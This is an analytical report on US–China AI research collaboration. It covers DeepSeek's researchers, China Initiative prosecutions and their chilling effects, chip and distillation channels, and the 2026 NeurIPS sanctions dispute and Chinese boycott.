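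People who want tighter restrictions point out that Americans helped train some of DeepSeek's most accomplished researchers, which Zegart and Johnston call "a one-way knowledge transfer". Their opponents respond that most of DeepSeek's researchers never left China and needed neither visas nor joint papers, so restricting these could not have stopped them. Zegart and Johnston themselves conclude that the United States has to compete harder for talent and improve its own schools.

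The numbers fit all these positions because they show where people had been, not what they learned there. Someone who spent a year in California might have learned how to run large experiments, or might have been visiting a chemistry department. Authorship also doesn't always mean technical work. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 197 authors, including 30 in data annotation and 17 in business and compliance.

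The underlying records are also unreliable. OpenAlex has to match papers to people, and many different Chinese names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) checked OpenAlex's records for samples of 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe, and found that they often failed to separate people with the same name. For example, one record for "Zhiguo Zhang" appeared to combine three people.

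The DeepSeek study shows signs of the same problem. Its list of American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a fuel cell company. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, probably because OpenAlex combines his record with a namesake's. Mistakes like this credit people with foreign experience they never had, so the true share who stayed in China could be higher than 55 per cent. But OpenAlex can also split one person's career between several records, and it misses anyone who studied abroad without publishing, which would hide real foreign experience. The study supports the broad finding that DeepSeek drew mainly on people trained in China, but its exact percentages are unreliable.

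### Tracing research to the army and the police

To show that a joint project helped the Chinese armed forces, an investigator would have to trace a method from the project into a weapon and show that the engineers could not have got it from the published paper. Most studies establish much less. MERICS, for instance, found that a researcher at the German military's university in Munich had written a 2022 paper on satellite and aerial images with colleagues from a Chinese military university. Extracting information from such images is one step towards automated targeting. The subject and the partner are good reasons for concern, but MERICS matched keywords with institutions, so it could not determine whether anyone used the result.

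*Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes a Chinese Academy of Engineering document about a 12-year partnership between a Chinese institution and an American professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research. According to the document, the partnership helped China create materials and methods for "cutting-edge defense weapons" and catch up with more advanced countries.

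A Chinese official body says that this collaboration contributed to weapons, which is much stronger evidence than a count of papers. But it is only one case, chosen by a committee that was looking for harm, and institutions often exaggerate their achievements. It also concerns materials science, where making a good sample can take years of laboratory practice. The same may not apply to AI, since a partner can often download the code and run it the same afternoon.

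Investigators can also start from the Chinese military's contract records. CSET studied 338 organisations that won AI-related contracts from the military and found that close to three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts. The records identify suppliers that a foreign researcher might not suspect, but they do not show where a supplier learned its methods. Checking whether the suppliers' engineers had co-authored papers with foreign laboratories or studied at them would be a better test than counting papers, but it would not show whether the engineers could have learned the same things in China.

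### What comes back from China

Western laboratories also learn from China, and often in the same way, by reading what Chinese researchers publish. In 2024 DeepSeek described group relative policy optimisation, a cheaper way to train a model by trial and error. The model answers one question several times and a program scores each answer. Training then favours the answers that did better than the rest of the group, using

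advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of four answers are right and score 1, and the other two score 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. An older method needed a second neural network, often as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer ought to be. DeepSeek's method saves memory and computing power by leaving out the second network. The French company Mistral used a modified version of DeepSeek's method to train Magistral, its first reasoning model, in 2025.

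Chinese models can also help developers elsewhere build their own. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Inkling, a Western model whose developers could lawfully learn from Moonshot's Kimi because Moonshot had released it openly. American companies forbid equivalent use of GPT or Claude. The example is fair, although Sequoia invests in AI companies and has an interest in looser rules.

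Neither Mistral nor Inkling's developers needed a Chinese co-author, so these cases are stronger evidence for open publication than for joint projects. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* provides better evidence for joint projects. It compares similar papers written with and without partners from the other country, and the joint papers had more impact throughout the period studied. However, researchers who find good partners abroad may already be better researchers, and matching papers on recorded features cannot fully rule that out.

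Britain may depend on these ties more than China does, which would make it hard for a British government to slow China down without also slowing Britain. MERICS found that Chinese partners took part in 21 per cent of British AI papers in 2021, while British partners took part in an average of 3 per cent of China's English-language AI papers between 2017 and 2021.

### Chips, remote computing and copied answers

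Computing power seems to matter far more to Chinese companies in 2026 than academic partners do. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by renting chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

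That estimate comes from unnamed sources, and a company hurt by a rule may overstate the damage. But The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that delays have already begun, including to Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. It attributes them to both the new American limits on overseas computing and tighter protection against distillation of American models.

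Distillation is probably the next most important channel. It passes on some of what an American company has learned without anyone leaving the company or writing a paper. According to a Fudan University memo on the dispute, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories over more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output.

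It is uncertain how much Chinese laboratories gain from distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that each generation of American models gives Chinese developers gains they can keep, and that these could soon speed up AI research itself. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that a laboratory without a full training process for some skill can improve rapidly through distillation, but that much other distillation only cleans up data the laboratory already has. Chan told Congress that copying can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made real innovations of their own. These accounts are compatible, since a good research team can get more out of the same copied answers than a poor one.

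Chips, conversations and papers cannot be measured in a common unit, so any ranking of them involves judgement. Still, Moonshot expects the loss of overseas computing to delay each of its models by at least six months, while none of the studies of joint papers estimates a delay. Hiring an engineer from a leading American company probably ranks between distillation and academic co-authorship, because the engineer may know how to avoid months of failed experiments. An ordinary joint paper on open methods belongs near the bottom.

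Academic projects can overlap with more important ways of getting resources that are scarce in China. A professor might give a Chinese co-author remote access to restricted chips, or let them use an account to collect an American model's answers in bulk. Universities can control both kinds of access and still let the two researchers publish together.

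## What restrictions have cost and whom they have affected

The China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is the American restriction whose harms are best known. The department started it to fight economic espionage, hacking and the theft of trade secrets, but increasingly used it against university scientists. Researchers have had several years to study its effects, whereas the funding bans of 2026 are too recent for that.

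### What prosecutors charged

According to a December 2021 analysis by MIT Technology Review, the department prosecuted at least 150 defendants in 77 cases (The Daily Northwestern, 2025), and nearly 90 per cent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage (The China Project, *U.S. drops ‘China Initiative’ case against MIT professor*, 2022).

Some of these cases clearly involved spying. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal aircraft engine technology from American companies. But only about a quarter of the 77 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers ordinary theft of trade secrets as well as theft for a foreign government.

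Prosecutors indicted about 20 US-based academics but formally accused only one of stealing secrets, The Wire China reported. They charged the others with offences such as grant fraud, lying on tax forms and failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. Law360's *'Overheated'* found that more of the academic cases had ended in dismissal than in conviction.

A scientist who applies for a federal grant has to list other jobs and sources of money so that the agency can check whether the applicant has promised the same months of work to two employers or is taking money twice for the same project. Allison Lerner, a former inspector general of the National Science Foundation, has defended disclosure cases, saying they are about more than paperwork. These cases are also easier to bring than espionage cases, which require a prosecutor to trace a secret to a foreign government. A prosecutor can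 prove a false statement by showing that the form was wrong in a way that mattered and that the scientist knew it.

US prosecutors often failed to prove that researchers had hidden ties to China. In September 2021 a federal judge acquitted Anming Hu, a Chinese Canadian engineer in Tennessee accused of hiding a post in China to get research money from NASA. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) counted his case among seven failed prosecutions under the Justice Department's China Initiative.

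Fewer than three-quarters of China Initiative cases had ended without a conviction by December 2021. Critics often say that three-quarters produced no conviction, but that figure includes cases that were still open at the time.

The Justice Department dropped the name "China Initiative" in February 2022 after a review and returned to focusing on economic espionage and trade-secret theft, according to ASEE Prism (2022). By then the programme was so unpopular that prosecutors in two cases asked judges to forbid any mention of it in court, fearing jurors would sympathise with the defendants.

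### Gang Chen and Charles Lieber

Prosecutors did not accuse either of the two most famous defendants, both at leading Massachusetts universities, of spying. One of them, MIT engineering professor Gang Chen, faced charges in January 2021 over an Energy Department grant application that allegedly left out several Chinese affiliations. The government dropped the case a year later. According to NCJA's summary of an Associated Press report, prosecutors had received new information and could no longer meet their burden of proof. The National Academies' *Case against U.S. Engineering Professor Gang Chen Is Dismissed* reports that prosecutors now acknowledge Chen did not unlawfully conceal anything.

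In December 2021, a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to federal investigators about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan and of tax offences over payments from a Chinese university. The Pentagon had given projects he led more than $8 million since 2009. Lieber served two days in prison and six months under house arrest, and paid a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution.

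Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) reports Georgetown analyst Emily Weinstein's view that the Justice Department should keep research integrity cases, even Lieber's, separate from espionage. This seems right, because Lieber's lies seriously breached the rules for grant holders but did not establish that he had passed on anything secret.

Lieber arrived in Shenzhen in April 2025 to become founding director of i-BRAIN, a state-funded institute that works on connecting electronics to the brain. The technology could help paralysed patients move, and Chinese military scientists have studied it as a way to sharpen soldiers' mental agility. Reuters (2026) found that Lieber has better facilities in Shenzhen than he had at Harvard, where he shared chip-making equipment with more than 1,600 users a year. His Shenzhen laboratory has its own lithography machine,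 worth about $2 million, and access to a research centre with 2,000 primate cages. A researcher who co-wrote papers with him at Harvard has joined him. By August 2026 Lieber also held a chair at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, according to Tsinghua SIGS's *Professor Charles M. Lieber Elected Member of the European Academy of Engineering* (2026).

Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, calls Lieber "Exhibit A" for the weakness of American legal tools. Emily de La Bruyère, who runs a consultancy on China, told Reuters that the government had identified and punished Lieber, and that this "did nothing to stop the big-picture trend".

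Both treat the move as having happened despite the prosecution, but the prosecution may also have helped cause it. Before his arrest, Lieber had a Harvard laboratory and a part-time arrangement with a Chinese university. Afterwards, he had a criminal record and little prospect of another American grant, while Shenzhen offered him an institute. He might have gone anyway, since the neuroscientist John Donoghue of Brown University says China's support for primate research would attract many people in the field. But if the aim of the case was to keep Lieber's tacit knowledge out of China, it failed badly.

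### How fear spread beyond the people charged

Far more scientists were investigated than appeared in court. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, wrote to universities about scientists' undisclosed foreign ties. *Science* reported in 2023 that the letters concerned 246 scientists, most of them Asian, and that 103 had lost their jobs. Most were never charged with a crime, so they had no trial at which to clear their names.

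A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear suspicion or punishment. The best-known attempt to measure it in this area is *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by the Princeton sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues. They analysed survey responses, collected between December 2021 and March 2022, from 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities.

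Of these scientists, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them. Yet 89 per cent said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology, so the programme had frightened many people who wanted to help the United States.

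The survey is good evidence of fear, but it cannot establish how much of that fear the China Initiative caused. Xie and colleagues surveyed each person once and had no earlier answers for comparison. Scientists who felt strongly may have been more likely to take part. They also responded after two years of the pandemic, when violence against Asian Americans was in the news and gave people other reasons to feel unsafe.

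Records of where scientists publish from are less prone to this kind of bias. Xie and colleagues used them to trace a steady rise in the number of Chinese-origin scientists leaving the United States for China. But the rise began before 2018, as Chinese universities grew richer, so the prosecutions can have caused only part of it.

Researchers still seem to be afraid, although the programme has ended. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China in April 2026 that people worry about whether even to give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a leading public university said that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". Giving a talk on published work is normally legal, and the professor's own research is in the public domain. No official intended these effects, which are worst for people with family, friends or former teachers in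 China.

### What happened to the research

Ruixue Jia and colleagues came closer to measuring cause and effect in *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024). They used the publication records of more than 113,000 American scientists between 2010 and 2021. Some had written papers with Chinese colleagues before the NIH began its inquiries in 2018, while others had worked only with partners in other foreign countries. The researchers then compared how the two groups' output changed:

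effect = change for scientists with Chinese partners − change for scientists with other foreign partners

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a cut in the NIH's budget. Scientists with Chinese partners became less productive compared with the others, especially when the researchers accounted for how often papers were cited. The decline was larger in fields that had received more NIH money and had done more joint work with China, where investigations would matter most.

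The investigations therefore probably caused at least part of the decline. The main doubt is the pandemic, which affected the two groups differently because laboratories in China closed first and the country kept its borders largely shut until January 2023. The result also concerns medical and biological research, where partners often exchange samples or share equipment. AI researchers can exchange code and work remotely, so their losses may be smaller.

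For AI, the main evidence is the finding by Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues that joint Chinese-American papers have more impact than similar papers from one country alone. This is a correlation, and citations are an imperfect measure of impact. Scientists tend to cite people they know, so some of the extra citations may come from the authors having acquaintances in both countries rather than from better science.

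Even if working together improves the papers, the study does not estimate the harm restrictions cause, which depends on which collaborations they stop. Ending a few routine projects would do much less harm than separating the best teams, and people who give up collaborating out of caution are not a random sample of collaborators. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania told The Wire China that it would be a "massive loss" if researchers withdrew into silos, though Rao's examples, innovations from DeepSeek and Alibaba, spread through open publication.

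### Who stayed in the United States

Most leading Chinese AI researchers at American institutions stayed after 2018, which suggests that the China Initiative did not drive them out. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment followed up on 100 leading AI researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 were still at American institutions.

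This is reassuring about people who had already settled, but it does not prove that the prosecutions did no harm. No one can know how many would have stayed without them, and someone who stays can still stop applying for grants or turn down Chinese visitors. AI researchers also had unusually good reasons to stay. American companies were by then offering them very large salaries, which a biologist with a nervous university administration could not expect.

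The flow of newcomers has changed more. Carnegie's later figures show that China overtook the United States between 2022 and 2025 as the place where most NeurIPS authors work. The professor at the public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University. One reason is American visa rules. Since 2020 a presidential order has kept out many graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion. Another reason is that Tsinghua graduates can now do advanced work in Beijing or Hangzhou, which was much harder 15 years ago. These figures don't show how much each reason contributed to the change.

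The United States still has a lot to lose if fewer people come. Its companies and institutions rely heavily on talent from China, according to a KrASIA report on recruiters at the 2025 conference. One employer's staff there talked to candidates in both English and Chinese.

### The NeurIPS dispute

On 23 March 2026 the foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook for that year's conference. The handbook said that US sanctions law barred the foundation from providing "services", including peer review and publication, to sanctioned institutions. It linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers sanctions for the US Treasury.

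Chinese researchers tried the tool and found companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk in it. Under the new wording, Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference, could no longer submit papers, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The rule also appeared to cover anyone who wrote a paper with these companies' staff, wherever they worked.

On 25 March, the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it (Caixin, *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants*, 2026). Two researchers at Tencent turned down senior roles. The next day, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for technology professionals, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, *China Science Body Condemns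 NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, 2026).

People outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers that year despite having no connection to any sanctioned institution. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reported that others suggested moving the foundation out of the United States.

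On 27 March CAST announced that it would stop paying for scholars to attend NeurIPS. Baptista of Reuters reported that NeurIPS reversed the policy soon afterwards. The organisers said that the link had covered far more restrictions than the law required. In a statement still on their website, they blame a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers and "deeply apologize for the alarm" (NeurIPS, 2026).

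The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) did not withdraw its measures. Its *Statement* (2026) bars researchers who apply for CAST-funded projects from listing NeurIPS 2026 papers among their representative achievements. This is narrower than press reports that CAST would no longer count NeurIPS papers as academic achievements. CAST still recognises such a paper's academic influence if a Chinese scientific society has evaluated it, and universities and other funders could go on counting the papers.

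Even a narrow rule can frighten people, especially when it comes from a body close to the party-state. The Chinese organisation's rule also had a chilling effect. A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared that doing so might look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers.

### Why the search tool caught too many companies

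The tool covers several Treasury lists that have very different consequences. The SDN list is the strictest, since Americans may do almost no business with anyone on it. Another list names companies that the Treasury connects with China's military or surveillance industries, including Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii, and Americans may not buy or sell these companies' securities. Someone who typed "Huawei" into the tool would get a match and could easily conclude that Americans may not do business with the company at all, although the entry only restricts trading in its securities.

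| List | Kept by | Main restriction | Papers at NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list | Treasury | Nearly all business with Americans | Barred |
| Chinese military-industrial companies | Treasury | Trading in the companies' securities | Allowed |
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Exports of American goods and technology | Allowed |

The mistake was easy to make. A summary that Caixin published with its report wrongly said Huawei and SenseTime were on the SDN list. Tang also wrongly described the new rule as covering only that list, which was the scope of the older, narrower policy.

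NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* says that, even under the corrected rule, the conference cannot accept a paper from anyone on the SDN list, or from anyone it reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with a listed party. Tang counts about 873 Chinese entities on the list. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, thinks the organisers should at least say whether they have asked the Treasury for exemptions. Asking might be worthwhile, because in 2004 the Treasury office that administers the list reversed a ruling that would have made journals get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba.

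### IEEE and Huawei in 2019

Something similar had happened in May 2019, when the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. IEEE, the large American association of electrical and electronics engineers, then told its journal editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers, though they could still submit their own. The worry was that an unpublished manuscript might contain technology that needed an export licence, so sending it to a reviewer at Huawei could count as an illegal export.

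The China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with IEEE's communications society, and a professor at Peking University resigned from the boards of IEEE journals. Within days IEEE obtained a clarification from the Commerce Department and lifted the ban.

The two organisations were dealing with different laws, but both read a restriction too broadly and backed down within about a week. Both had an incentive to be overcautious, because a scientific society that breaks sanctions or export law can face heavy penalties, while one that wrongly turns away a reviewer normally faces only complaints. Chinese researchers changed that incentive by threatening to leave in large numbers, since neither organisation could easily run its reviews without them. An individual scholar at a sanctioned company, or one from a country with fewer researchers, doesn't have that leverage.

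The reaction was harsher in 2026. This time CAST kept its penalty after the apology, and national scientific bodies approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making those conferences more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

### Chinese participation in Sydney

NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller gatherings in Atlanta and Paris. The boycott's effect on submissions will become clear once someone counts the accepted papers by country. For comparison, NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 21,575 valid submissions to the main track in 2025, of which the conference accepted 5,290. Chinese institutions were the largest contributors that year.

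The programme gives no sign of a complete break. A Peking University researcher is a tutorial chair, and someone from the Chinese company Ant Group helps run the datasets track. Tie-Yan Liu, who spent more than 20 years at Microsoft and now heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is an invited speaker in Sydney. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he is the first serving member of a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue. But organisers and speakers are a few prominent people, and a doctoral student who needs Chinese grants may have chosen not to take part.

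The China Computer Federation lowered IJCAI, an older AI conference that met in Bremen in August, from the top grade to the second in its rankings, which Chinese universities use in deciding on promotions. Authors in China still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60 per cent of the total, 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reported. Official disapproval may therefore deter fewer people than one would expect, though submitting to a lower-ranked conference carries less political risk than defying a boycott.

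Many Chinese authors did not make it to the conference in Bremen. China had the most registrations, 669, but 雷峰网's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants than that. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, said that visa officers at the consulate in Guangzhou had refused many applications. The refusals did not involve American law. These researchers' papers appeared as usual, but they missed the conversations between sessions, where people share much of the tacit knowledge at a conference.

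### Separation that began in China

Some of the decline in contact comes from Chinese decisions, which American critics of the restrictions tend to say little about. China's border closure lasted nearly three years and stopped most academic visits. In 2020 the science ministry told evaluators of basic research that about a third of a scientist's representative papers should normally be in Chinese journals, which reduced the reward for publishing abroad with a foreign partner. The exit controls of 2026 can keep an AI specialist in China even if they have a visa and an invitation from a foreign university.

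China's own restrictions make it harder to estimate the harm done by American ones. If a joint project ends in 2026, the American partner may have feared a Pentagon review, the Chinese partner may have been unable to get permission to travel, or both may have found good colleagues closer to home. One side's restrictions can also provoke the other's, as in the NeurIPS dispute.

### What security the restrictions bought

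Defenders accept that the restrictions do some damage but consider it necessary for security. Gerstell told Reuters that "China has weaponised against us our own openness". On this view, lost papers are not evidence against the restrictions, because a policy meant to stop certain collaborations will reduce their number. Defenders can also say that there is no record of the thefts that deterrence prevents, such as when a scientist decides against selling a secret because another went to prison.

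These are fair points, but a government that burdens thousands of people should have some evidence of a benefit. Convictions such as Xu's are the clearest evidence. They stopped particular people from stealing particular technology without requiring innocent scientists to give up lawful work. Disclosure rules have a plausible benefit too, since an agency that knows about a second job can object to it. The government could enforce most of these rules through civil penalties or the loss of a grant, without a criminal trial.

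There is also some evidence that the China Initiative harmed Chinese research. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-authors?* (2023), the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues followed Chinese researchers who had written papers with Americans. After the programme began, the average quality of their publications fell, and so did the quality of their co-authors. The declines were largest for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated. This suggests that good American partners were hard to replace, at least at first.

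That is a success for people who want to slow Chinese science in general, but it is much weaker support for the national security argument. The study covered research of all kinds and judged quality mainly by academic standards, so the loss may have affected cancer research as much as radar research. No one has shown that the restrictions delayed a Chinese weapon or made a police surveillance system less accurate.

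Most of the programme's demonstrable security benefits came from prosecuting spies and thieves, while its cases against academics over their paperwork did much to frighten people who had stolen nothing. The Justice Department's decision in 2022 to return to espionage and trade secrets fits that evidence well. The 2026 grant rules take the opposite approach by applying to everyone who works with a listed institution, whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing.
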